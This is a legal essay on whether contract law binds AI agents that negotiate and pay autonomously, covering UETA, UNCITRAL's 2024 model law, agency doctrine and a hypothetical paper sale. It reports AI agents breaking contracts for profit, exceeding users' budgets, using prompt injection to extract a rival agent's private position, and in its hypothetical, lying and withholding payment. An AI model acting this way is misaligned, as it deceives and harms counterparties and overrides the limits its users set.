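# Can contractual duties be imposed on AI agents that transact autonomously?

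## What a contractual duty is, and how software came to make contracts

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. People have long made contracts through others, as when a company signs through a director or a farmer sells cattle through an auctioneer. They now also make contracts through AI agents, which are programs, usually running on a language model, that pursue a goal and take actions such as negotiating or paying without a person reviewing each step. The deployer is whoever uses an AI agent to make or perform contracts. The developer is the firm that builds the agent or its underlying model, and the counterparty is the other side of the contract.

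The word "agent" can cause confusion because it already had a legal meaning. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and what the agent agrees to within that authority binds the principal. An AI agent doesn't meet this definition because it is not a person, and lawyers disagree about how far the law should treat it as if it did.

An AI agent can settle a price, make a false statement about the goods and then fail to pay for them. Who, if anyone, has broken a duty? Many lawyers think ordinary contract law already places the duty on the deployer. Others want further duties for deployers and developers, code that enforces the bargain, duties that the AI agent itself owes, or AI agents built by their developers to keep commitments. These proposals are not all answers to the same question, since "binding" an AI agent can mean quite different things.

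### The parts of a contractual duty

Suppose a gardener promises to prune a homeowner's trees by Friday for $300. The bargain contains two duties, to prune and to pay. Each duty has a debtor, who owes it, and a creditor, who is entitled to it. Lawyers use these words for any duty, not only debts of money. Each duty also has a content, which may be as simple as pruning certain trees by Friday, and consequences if the debtor fails to perform it.

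The creditor can also release the debtor, who cannot release himself. A homeowner, for example, may tell a gardener not to bother pruning a tree. English law generally requires a deed, or something given in return, for a release to be valid, while the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most US commercial law, lets a party give up a claim for breach in a signed record. Under both, the creditor holds the power to release, which distinguishes a duty from a plan. Someone who merely intends to prune a tree can change their mind when a better job comes along. A program treats payment as a plan if it recalculates at every step whether paying is still worthwhile.

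A debtor that fails to perform without a legal excuse is in breach. The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the creditor in the position it would have been in had the debtor performed. Sometimes a court will order the debtor to perform, and the creditor may end the contract after a serious breach. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, the debtor is normally liable even if it was not at fault, so a firm that fails to make a payment it owes cannot normally avoid liability by proving that it chose its payment software with care. German law requires fault for damages, but presumes it until the debtor shows otherwise.

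### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

Two parties make a contract when one makes an offer, meaning a definite proposal that it is willing to be bound by, and the other accepts it. The common law also requires that each side give something in exchange and that the parties intend legal consequences. Under the objective test, a court considers what a reasonable person would have understood from the parties' words and conduct, so it does not need to establish what either party actually thought.

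The standard English authority is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after seeing a sample. He thought the oats were old, but they were new. The judges held that his private belief about their age did not by itself free him from the bargain. An American court went further in *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), where a man wrote out a sale of his farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

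A test of this kind suits machines rather well. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, suggest that it may accommodate offers and acceptances from an AI system, provided the system works within limits set by people who do intend legal relations. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that two AI agents leave a digital record of their dealings, which might make their agreement easier to establish than one between people, whose dealings are messier. Holder and McDonald do see a difficulty where the agents settle terms that no human has read, because English textbooks still speak of a "meeting of minds". That worry looks overstated. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934) a café owner signed a contract without reading it, and the court held her to the small print. (She was buying a cigarette vending machine.)

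The more serious limit on the objective test is that it protects a party who reasonably believed the other side agreed, but not one who knew the other side had made a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece, which made the skins far too cheap. The buyer must have realised this, and so could not enforce the contract. US law reaches similar results but sets more conditions. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, may let a party escape a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake went to a basic assumption of the contract, had a material effect against that party, and was not a risk that party bore. It must also be true either that the other party knew or had reason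 to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

Gilbert + Tobin describe an example that shows why the limit matters for software. A US user persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to "accept" one dollar for a new car. The chatbot used words of acceptance, but it is hard to imagine a reasonable buyer believing that the dealer meant to sell at that price. It would be harder to tell that the dealer didn't mean to sell if the discount were 30%, and harder still if the buyer were also a program.

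### Performance, disclosure and good faith

Performance means doing what the contract requires, such as delivering the right goods in the right quantity at the right time, or paying the right sum of money. Some contracts require a result, such as the delivery of paper, and others require only reasonable effort. A surgeon, for example, does not usually promise a cure.

A disclosure duty requires a party to tell its counterparty certain facts, or to correct a false impression it has given. Under English law, a party negotiating at arm's length may usually stay silent about what it knows, but it may not mislead. Holder and McDonald state that a party can undo a contract for misrepresentation if a false statement of fact induced it to agree. If a statement was true when a party made it but becomes false before the deal closes, that party has to correct it.

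Good faith is the duty to deal honestly and, in many legal systems, by reasonable standards of fair dealing. The Uniform Commercial Code imposes this duty in the performance and enforcement of every contract it covers, but not in the negotiations beforehand. The German duty is wider. Section 242 of the German Civil Code requires debtors to perform as good faith demands, and courts have built a large body of doctrine on that sentence. A separate provision creates duties of consideration from the moment negotiations begin. Those duties can include volunteering a fact that is plainly decisive for the other side.

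English law has no general duty of good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the would-be buyers of a company argued that the sellers' promise to stop negotiating with anyone else carried an implied duty to negotiate with them in good faith. The House of Lords rejected the argument because such a duty conflicts with each side's freedom to pursue its own interest. English judges deal with unfair dealing through narrower rules, such as the rule on misrepresentation, although since 2013 several have read a duty of good faith into long-term contracts that depend on close cooperation. An AI agent that keeps quiet about an awkward fact during a negotiation could therefore put its deployer in breach of a duty in Germany but not in England.

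### From slot machines to AI agents that pay

The oldest contracting machines made no decisions. Gilbert + Tobin's account starts with the parking machine, whose operator sets the terms. The machine or a sign beside it displays them, and the driver accepts by putting in a coin. An English court analysed a car park this way in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), treating the machine as a standing offer from its owner.

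From the 1970s, companies used electronic data interchange (EDI) to send orders and invoices between their computers in a standard format. A retailer's system could, for example, reorder soap when the shelves ran low. Holder and McDonald describe EDI as a conduit. It carried out rules that people had written, and anyone could trace an order back to a specific human instruction. Legislatures later passed statutes confirming that a contract does not fail merely because computers made it.

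In the 1990s, people began to use programs to shop. BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting released in 1995, compared the prices of music CDs across online stores, and several stores promptly blocked it. Kasbah, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further and let users create programs to buy and sell for them. A user set a target price, a limit and a rule for how quickly to move from one to the other, and the programs then negotiated. Airline pricing and algorithmic share trading used the same idea on a very large scale. Gilbert + Tobin point out that in algorithmic trading, neither side knows the price at the moment of sale. Lawyers could still say that both sides intended it, because each had chosen a program that follows fixed rules.

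That explanation fits language-model agents less well, because the deployer has no rule that it wrote and could have read. It has given an instruction such as "get us a good price on paper", and the model has filled in the rest. Gilbert + Tobin attribute the change to the move away from deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, but that is not quite the right distinction, because a language model can also be run deterministically.

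These agents only recently became able to pay. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reported the launch of Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) reported that OpenAI shelved in-chat checkout in early 2026 and returned in November with a different product.

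### What AI agents can buy and sign for in late 2026

That product is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI is offering it first to US Pro subscribers, for use with its personal agents, called dots (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps in a purchase. The user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The payment network then issues a token that stands in for the card, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number.

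A person still decides on every purchase, so Wagman is right to call such an agent "a faster checkout button". But *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes OpenAI as expecting that users will eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Visa's network would in principle let such agents buy at more than 175 million merchant locations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. In practice, some of the most important sellers refuse them. Amazon stops AI agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced in November that it would restrict them, much as the music stores did with BargainFinder.

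Companies have gone further than consumers. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate supplier deals with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, in Chinese, relays an interview with Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio. Keil said that large companies used not to negotiate purchases under $50,000 because they lacked the staff. By his account, customers first approve each step of a negotiation, then let the software negotiate alone over thousands of dollars, and later over hundreds of thousands. People stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is selling the product, so his figures call for some caution, but it is plausible that companies are giving AI agents the contracts their staff had no time to negotiate.

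AI agents now often act on both sides of a deal. Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, reported that a Russian conference in November announced the country's first cross-border deal between two AI agents, one Russian and one Indian. A conference announcement is weak evidence that such deals are routine. A study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives better evidence of how they go, since it ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. PYMNTS reports that warm agents generally did better than ruthless ones, because opposing agents tended to walk away from the ruthless ones. But one high-performing agent used prompt injection, meaning text that the opposing model mistakes for an instruction, to extract the other side's private bargaining position. Contract law has rules about lying and silence, but it has not yet had occasion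 to form one about prompt injection.

### Three meanings of "binding an AI agent"

To say that something binds an AI agent to a contract may mean any of the following:

1. legal liability: a person is legally liable for what the AI agent does;
2. technical constraint: a mechanism leaves the AI agent no other course; or
3. disposition: the AI agent tends to comply, because of its training or its instructions.

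Holder and McDonald explain that under current English law an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be a party to a contract, so the contract and any liability for breaching it belong to the person or firm that deployed the system. They call the deployer's liability "vicarious", which is a loose use of the word, because vicarious liability means answering for somebody else's wrong, and a deployer that fails to pay has broken its own promise. The deployer's duties remain valid even if its AI agent breaches every contract it makes.

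Technical constraints, unlike contractual duties, don't need a court to enforce them. ChatGPT Wallet will not release a payment until the user has approved it, whatever the AI agent outputs. A smart contract, a program that automatically carries out some or all of an agreement, usually on a blockchain, can hold a buyer's money and pay it out on delivery. But neither mechanism can establish whether the payment is actually due. The approval step in ChatGPT Wallet also protects only the user, by preventing unwanted purchases, and gives a seller no assurance that the AI agent will pay what its deployer owes.

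An AI agent's disposition is how it in fact behaves when it could do otherwise. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language-model agents negotiate a supplier contract and then carry it out over several rounds. The agents frequently broke the contract for extra profit, even when it was easy to keep. Instructions can change how agents behave. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*, Anthropic staff traded books through AI agents in September. Agents told to be tough did slightly better for their users, while some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their users' lists so that every participant would get one. But agents don't always follow instructions. Gilbert + Tobin cite a study in which AI agents shopping for a phone went well over the user's maximum budget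 about 10% of the time.

Arguments about AI agents and contracts go wrong when they confuse these meanings. Evidence that AI agents break agreements does not show that the law fails to bind their deployers. Even when a deployer is clearly liable, a supplier may go unpaid because the invoice is too small to sue over.

### A paper contract

The following transaction is invented, but nothing in it is beyond the AI agents that companies already use.

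A printing firm deploys an AI agent to buy paper, and a paper mill deploys one to sell it. No employee of either firm reads the messages as the agents exchange them. The mill's agent falsely states that the mill has already reserved the stock. The printer's agent then agrees to buy ten deliveries at $2,000 each, for a total of $20,000.

Later the printer's agent asks the price of one extra delivery. The mill's agent mistakenly quotes $200, though the mill's price is still $2,000, and the printer's agent accepts the quote.

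The ten original deliveries arrive. The printer's agent pays for nine of them and withholds the last $2,000.

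## The view that the duty binds whoever uses the AI agent

The printing firm's AI agent withheld the last $2,000 for the paper. On the simplest view, the firm owes that money even though software withheld it. An AI agent is a tool on this view, so whatever it offers, accepts, states or fails to pay counts as the deployer's own act. The deployer therefore has all the ordinary contract duties it would have if it had ordered the paper by telephone.

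There are good reasons to hold the printer to the contract. The mill could not see the printer's instructions to its agent or check whether the agent was following them. It received an order from the printer's system, and under the objective test a reasonable seller would treat that as the printer's order. The printer chose the software, set its spending limit and kept the paper. Unlike the AI agent, it also has money that a court can order it to pay. If the printer could escape a contract by blaming its agent, it would be tempted to do so whenever the price of paper fell, and few mills would want to sell to it.

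The view is also easy to apply. Common-law liability for breach does not normally depend on fault, so a court does not have to find out why the agent withheld the payment, which could be very hard with a language model.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held an airline responsible for what its chatbot said. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Still, a higher court seems unlikely to accept the airline's argument.

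### Electronic agents in US law

The main law on this subject is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute for the US states that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved in 1999. According to the US law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures, and a federal statute, E-SIGN, covers much of the same ground.

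UETA's term for contracting software is "electronic agent". Section 2 defines this as a computer program, or other automated means, that someone uses independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. The definition does not depend on how the program works, so it covers a system that reorders soap when stock runs low, and it seems to cover a language model that negotiates the price of paper. ChatGPT Wallet is a simpler case, because the user approves each purchase and that approval can be the acceptance.

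Section 14 of UETA deals with the objection that no human agreed to anything by allowing two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. Massachusetts enacted this rule almost word for word (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). Under UETA's official comments, which are not binding but which courts often consult, the human intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The printer intended to buy paper when it set its agent to work, and it did not need to form a new intention for each message.

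That establishes that there can be a contract. Section 9 addresses whose contract it is through attribution, the legal step that treats what a system did as the act of a particular person. An electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". On its own, this rule is circular, because the dispute is about whether the software's output was the person's act. The commissioners explain in their comment that a person's actions include those taken by an electronic agent, which is the person's tool. In their example, a firm programs a computer to send purchase orders when its stock reaches a certain level, and both the orders and the signatures on them are the firm's.

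UETA's drafters say in their introduction that it is not a general contracting statute and that it leaves attribution to other law. E-SIGN similarly protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Both statutes only remove the objection that a machine did the agreeing. They leave ordinary contract law, mainly the objective test, to connect the machine's messages to the printer. This is probably a strength, because the deployer's liability then does not depend on how a court reads a definition from 1999.

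### What the drafters foresaw about programs that learn

The commissioners knew that their view of electronic agents as tools might become outdated. In a comment on the definition of an electronic agent, they acknowledged assuming that such a program can perform only within the limits of its preset programming. But they thought it conceivable that, within UETA's useful life, programs would be able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by the legal scholars Tom Allen and Robin Widdison on computers that might learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If that happened, the commissioners wrote, courts could construe the definition to recognise the new capabilities.

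This could mean that courts might read the definition broadly, so that programs that learn still count as electronic agents, or that they might decide such programs are no longer tools and fall outside the rules for tools. The first reading fits UETA much better. UETA's purpose is to remove barriers to electronic trade, but a program outside the definition would lose the protection of section 14, which would leave contracts made by the most capable software the least certain.

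Proskauer nevertheless finds two weak points in the comments. The first is that they hold users responsible because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". That reason would no longer apply if an AI agent came to have something like a will. The second is the phrase "programing and use". With an old ordering system, the firm that programmed it and the firm that used it were usually the same, or at least wanted the same thing. But when one party develops a shopping agent and another uses it, the developer could design it to favour a retailer that pays the developer, even where the retailer's goods are poor value for the user.

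Neither point does much damage to the deployer's liability. Employees have wills of their own and still make contracts that bind their employers, so a lack of volition cannot be what makes the rule work. The better reasons are that the deployer put the agent into the market and that the counterparty reasonably relied on what it received. As for the biased shopping agent, it gives the user a grievance against the developer. An innocent retailer knows nothing about that grievance, and there is no good reason why it should go unpaid. (A retailer that paid for the bias is less innocent.)

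### Whether a deployer can undo its own agent's mistake

Some writers believe that UETA contains a large exception to deployers' responsibility for their AI agents. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a post by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, states that consumers may avoid transactions an AI agent enters into while shopping for them if nobody gave them an opportunity to prevent or correct an error. It therefore advises providers to build in confirmation prompts and purchase limits, so that users cannot later cancel. If this were right, the view that deployers answer for their AI agents would not hold for some consumer purchases, where users most need to know whether they are bound.

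The claim comes from section 10 of UETA, but the wording of that section is against it. Paragraph 2 lets people disown an electronic message that resulted from a mistake "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". A human must therefore have made the mistake, and the software must belong to the other party. The standard example is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's automated ordering system, which gives no chance to correct the number. To disown the order, the shopper must also notify the shop promptly, return the goods or follow the shop's reasonable instructions for dealing with them, and not have benefited from them.

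In an example from Proskauer, a user tells an AI agent to buy two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food", and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The user made no error, and the agent is the user's own, so the case fails both parts of the test. The commissioners write in their comment on section 10 that paragraph 2 "applies only to errors made by individuals". An error that results from the electronic agent is a system error, and the general law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching it.

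State legislatures sometimes alter the wording of a model statute, so the answer varies slightly between states. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10* keeps the commissioners' wording of the key phrase. The Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error* refers to the electronic agent of "a person", which might include the user's own. But the error must still be the individual's, and it must occur in a transmission between the parties to the transaction, which excludes an instruction that a user gives to their own software.

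There is a better argument in Nevada, where the statute covers "an error made in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" without specifying who made it (Public.Law, *NRS 719.270 Effect of change or error*). A dog owner there could argue that the statute applies because their AI agent made an error while dealing with the shop's automated checkout. But the difference from the uniform text may be only stylistic, and the comment on that text weighs against this reading. The argument would also fail if the checkout displayed the order and asked for confirmation before taking payment, because the shop would then have given an opportunity to correct the error, even if the AI agent confirmed the order without checking it.

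Paragraph 2 protects only individuals, so the paper mill, as a company, could not use it to withdraw the $200 quote in any of these states. Paragraph 1 is more useful to companies because it covers mistakes by machines as well as people. Suppose the mill and the printer had agreed that a buyer's agent must query any price less than half the previous one. If the printer's agent skipped that check and the mill had followed its part of the procedure, the mill could avoid the quote. Without such an agreement, the law of mistake governs the dispute under paragraph 3, which the parties cannot contract out of.

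### An instrumentality, not a legal agent

Deborah DeMott thinks it would be a mistake to turn to the law of agency if UETA leaves attribution to other law, even though agency law has centuries of rules about when one person's dealings bind another. DeMott was the sole Reporter, or lead drafter, of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, a 2026 article for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, DeMott describes agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", not as the legal agent of either.

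Mik (2026) sets out the article's reasoning in a review, *A Warning on Agentic AI*, and agrees with most of it. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The legal agent owes loyalty to the principal, stays under the principal's control and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs its own assets. An AI agent cannot consent, owe loyalty or pay. Becoming more complex does not give it legal capacity, which only a legislature can grant. On DeMott's account, the software's ability to operate without supervision is therefore legally irrelevant. DeMott also warns against borrowing selected parts of agency law by analogy, because the terms lose their meaning when detached from the rules that define them.

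A principal can normally refuse a contract if its legal agent had no authority to make it and the principal did nothing to suggest otherwise. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if the printer's software is a tool, the printer cannot defend itself by proving that the software bought more paper than it should have. The tool view is therefore tougher on deployers than agency law would be, and some lawyers doubt that it deals well with vague instructions or with AI agents that exceed their instructions.

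DeMott does see a use for one part of agency law, the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a principal that led a third party reasonably to believe that the agent had authority. DeMott suggests that this could provide "anchor points for liability" where somebody holds out a tool in dealings with others. Mik has two doubts. If the AI agent is a tool, its user is liable anyway and the doctrine adds nothing. The doctrine also depends on the third party seeing the principal and the agent as separate entities. A customer who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks of the bot as part of Amazon, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

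Mik's argument is more persuasive, at least for the paper contract. No employee of the mill read the messages, so nobody there formed a belief about the authority of the printer's software. To apply the doctrine, a court would have to ask what the mill's software reasonably believed about the printer's.

DeMott's argument concerns what an AI agent is under existing law, so it cannot show that a legislature would be wrong to create a new kind of legal person. Calling an AI agent a tool also does not settle whose tool it is. Many deployers rent their AI agents from a developer that runs them on its own computers, and a court needs some way to decide whether the agent is the deployer's tool or the developer's.

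### The international texts, from programming to use

It is harder to determine who is behind the software when the parties are in different countries. Kern points out in *From Code to Consent* that a party can sometimes rely on the law of its own country to argue that it never agreed to a contract. In the European Union, it can do so only if it would be unreasonable to judge its conduct by the law that governs the contract. Many countries have no statute on contracts made by autonomous software, so businesses there must guess what a court would do. In Germany, for example, the prevailing view among scholars is that AI is the user's tool. They reason that a user who puts such a system to work shows a general intention to contract through it, and that this intention covers whatever declarations the system makes.

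The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tries to reduce these differences by drafting conventions, which countries can join, and model laws, which have no force until a legislature adopts them. Its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce treats a message as the sender's own if it came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". UNCITRAL counts legislation based on or influenced by the Model Law in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions, and it also influenced UETA. But because the rule depends on programming, it suits a retailer that wrote its own ordering system and fits rather badly when a printing company has typed a sentence into somebody else's language model.

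The next step was a 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts. Article 12 covers contracts between a person and an "automated message system", or between two such systems. A court may not refuse to enforce such a contract solely because no natural person reviewed each action or the resulting contract. Kern reports that 20 countries have ratified the convention, and others have borrowed from it. In 2011 Australia added the substance of article 12 to its Electronic Transactions Act 1999 as section 15C. Like section 14 of UETA, these provisions protect the contract from one objection but do not identify the person it binds.

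UNCITRAL dealt with that in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislatures (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law applies to any "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act without needing a natural person to review its actions or intervene. It expressly includes systems that can give different outputs for the same input.

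Article 5 extends the earlier protection. Nobody may deny validity to a contract, or legal effect to a single action such as an offer, on the sole ground that no person was involved. An optional paragraph does the same for contracts that software performs. The word "sole" is important, because other objections remain available. A contract to sell stolen goods is no better for having been made by two machines. (Separate provisions, in article 6, cover contracts written in computer code.)

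Article 7, the most important provision for this view, applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on, for instance in the rules of a trading platform. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The test has moved from programming to use, which suits rented software much better. When a customer tells an AI agent to buy shoes, the customer is the one using the system for that purpose, even though the developer runs it.

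UNCITRAL acknowledges that the user will not always be obvious. Its guide describes the aim as finding the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. The relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who gained from the action and what the parties usually did. A person can be the user without knowing about each action the system takes. This test would easily cover the printer. A harder case would be a marketplace that sets the spending rules, picks the sellers and takes a fee from both sides, while the customer only ticks a box.

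The guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Attribution links their output to a person, not to the system itself. UNCITRAL avoided writing that these systems make "decisions" so that nobody would infer that they have a will. The model law does not displace agency law, and a person to whom it attributes an action may well be acting for somebody else.

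UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability. When the mill's agent falsely stated that the mill had reserved the stock, article 7 would make that the mill's statement, but the law of misrepresentation would determine whether the mill must compensate the printer. Similarly, paragraph 3 prevents the mill from denying that the $200 quote was its own merely because the quote was unexpected, but paragraph 4 leaves the consequences to other rules. A user who must pay for an AI agent's mistake also keeps any claim it may have against the developer.

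Under Article 10, unless the law provides otherwise, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule "on the sole ground that it used an automated system". UNCITRAL first considered a stricter rule requiring the operator to ensure that its system complied with the law, but dropped it because the operator might not be one of the contracting parties. Article 10 refers to rules of law, which agreed terms strictly are not, but the guide makes clear that it also covers failure to perform a binding contract. The printer therefore cannot escape liability by proving that its agent withheld the last $2,000 of its own accord.

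This is a good statement of the tool view, but there is little sign that legislatures are enacting it. The United Nations General Assembly recommended the text to all states in December 2024. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, dated 13 April 2026, lists no model law later than the one from 2022, so it records no enactment of the 2024 text. Mauritius had a chance to use the new wording in May 2026, but its parliament instead replaced the definition of "electronic agent" with the "automated message system" of the 2005 convention in *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*. The Act also copies the convention's rule about contracts without human review, but takes effect only when the government proclaims a date. The 2024 text may still spread through the Commonwealth, whose own model law on digital trade is meant to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's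 *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, article 7 is mainly useful as evidence of what a large group of governments could agree on.

### The mistaken $200 quote

The tool view would be harsh if it held deployers to every absurd output of their software. Article 8 of the 2024 model law is meant to soften this result. UNCITRAL made the article optional and put it in square brackets because some of those involved thought that existing law could already deal with unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with that law. The article is also in tension with UNCITRAL's usual principle that the same contract law should apply whatever medium the parties use.

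The starting point is that the mill bears the risk of what its own system does. It used the system to quote prices, so the $200 quote is the mill's. Under article 8, however, and unless the two firms have agreed otherwise, the printer may not rely on the quote if both of these conditions hold:

1. the mill could not reasonably have expected the quote; and
2. the printer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the mill did not expect it.

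The first condition is objective, so it does not depend on what anyone at the mill had in mind. The factors listed in the guide include the type of transaction, the usual practice between the parties and any information the mill had about its system. The mill had just sold ten deliveries at $2,000 each, and its price had not changed. It would never knowingly have sold another for $200. This fits the guide's definition of an unexpected action, which is one that would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms.

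The printer could reply that everyone knows language models make mistakes, so the mill should have expected one. But UNCITRAL wrote article 8 mainly for systems whose output is hard to predict, and the article would protect almost nobody who used one if they lost its protection just by knowing that such systems make mistakes. The reply would be much stronger if the mill's agent had dropped a zero from another quote the week before and the mill had kept using it.

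The second condition, which concerns what the printer knew about the mill's expectations, will probably decide the case. It is not enough that the printer recognised a bargain. Suppose an employee of the printing firm noticed the quote, realised the mill had left off a zero and decided to say nothing. The printer then knew of the mistake and cannot hold the mill to $200. The buyer of hare skins in *Hartog v Colin & Shields* lost for essentially this reason.

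In the example, no employee read the messages, but the mill can still succeed by showing that the printer ought to have known the price was a mistake. The printer had agreed to pay $2,000 for an identical delivery from the same mill, and a reasonable paper buyer who saw $200 would suspect a mistake at once. But if the mill had recently sold off surplus paper at 90% discounts, or its agent had described the price as a reward for a large order, a reasonable buyer might have thought the quote genuine. The mill would then have to deliver for $200. The mill would have a harder time avoiding a quote of $1,400, since sellers sometimes offer 30% off.

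The article has a gap here. The test in the guide is what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known, but it is unclear whether that person reads the messages or has sensibly left them to an AI agent. Under the second interpretation, the printer would benefit from not reading the messages. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but rejected the idea and left the matter to judges.

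If both conditions hold, the printer has no contract for an eleventh delivery at $200. It does not owe $2,000 for one either, because it never agreed to that price. The original ten deliveries are unaffected, and the printer must still pay what it owes for the last of them. If the mill had already sent the extra paper, article 8 would not determine what the printer should pay for it, so a court would need to look to other law.

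Courts in most places will have to decide without article 8, but they will often reach the same result. In England the mill could rely on *Hartog*. In the United States, section 10 of UETA leads to the law of mistake, including section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. The price was a basic assumption of the deal, and the mill's $1,800 loss is probably material. If the printer had reason to know of the mistake, the mill can avoid the contract, provided it did not bear the risk of the mistake.

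That last requirement could cause trouble for deployers. Under section 154 of the *Restatement*, a party bears the risk if it knows that it has only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but treats that knowledge as sufficient. A printer might argue that this describes any firm that lets a language model quote its prices. That argument should fail, because the mill knew what its paper cost. It did not know that its software would get the price wrong, which puts it in the same position as a firm whose clerk mistypes a number.

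American law is more favorable to the mill than article 8 in one respect, because the mill could plead unconscionability even if the printer had no reason to know of the mistake. But a $1,800 loss is unlikely to count as unconscionable for a company that has just made a $20,000 sale.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has adopted part of the tool view in a statute that does not mention contracts. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

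The rule removes only one defence. The plaintiff must still establish a claim, and the defendant may still present evidence that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. The section also appears beside California's general rule on negligence, and its reference to "harm" suggests injuries more than unpaid invoices. A court could perhaps apply it to the printer's missing $2,000, but the mill would hardly need it, because it can sue on the printer's promise to pay.

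The bill matters more when the plaintiff has no contract with the defendant, or when the deployer cannot pay a contract claim. It applies to the developer as well as the user. UNCITRAL's model law does not cover developers, so a counterparty that wants to sue one must find a duty outside the contract.

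## The view that users and developers need further duties of their own

California's bill stops both developers and users from blaming the AI, but it gives neither a new duty. Some lawyers who accept that a person must answer for what an AI agent does think both need further duties, and object to making the deployer solely responsible. Simply attributing the agent's acts to the deployer can bind a firm to terms that nobody there would have chosen. It also leaves the developer, who may be the only one able to fix the software, with no duty to the people who lose money.

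### Whether a vague instruction is enough for a contract

In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2017) calls a program a "mere tool" if it only helps someone decide, as a calculator does. She calls it a "black box" if it chooses terms, binds its owner to them, and reaches its choices in a way people cannot follow. She thinks existing US law probably does not enforce the contracts that black boxes negotiate.

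Scholz's argument starts from the objective test, under which a party must appear to intend a contract on particular terms. A general wish to make some contract is not enough. A firm that switches on a black box does not yet know what terms the program will reach. If the firm's instruction is vague enough, such as to buy whatever suits the business, it has promised nothing definite. Scholz anticipates the reply that people constantly sign standard forms without reading them, and answers that a form at least has fixed terms that the signer has chosen to ignore. She also doubts that there is any consideration, the exchange that the common law requires, because courts look for a bargain between the parties and here only the programs bargained.

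This argument is wrong about when the terms must be definite. They were open when the printer switched its agent on, but by the time the mill received an acceptance, they had been fixed at ten deliveries at $2,000 each. The objective test protects the mill's reasonable understanding of those definite terms. A manager who tells an employee to "get us some paper" is just as vague, yet the firm clearly must pay for what the employee orders.

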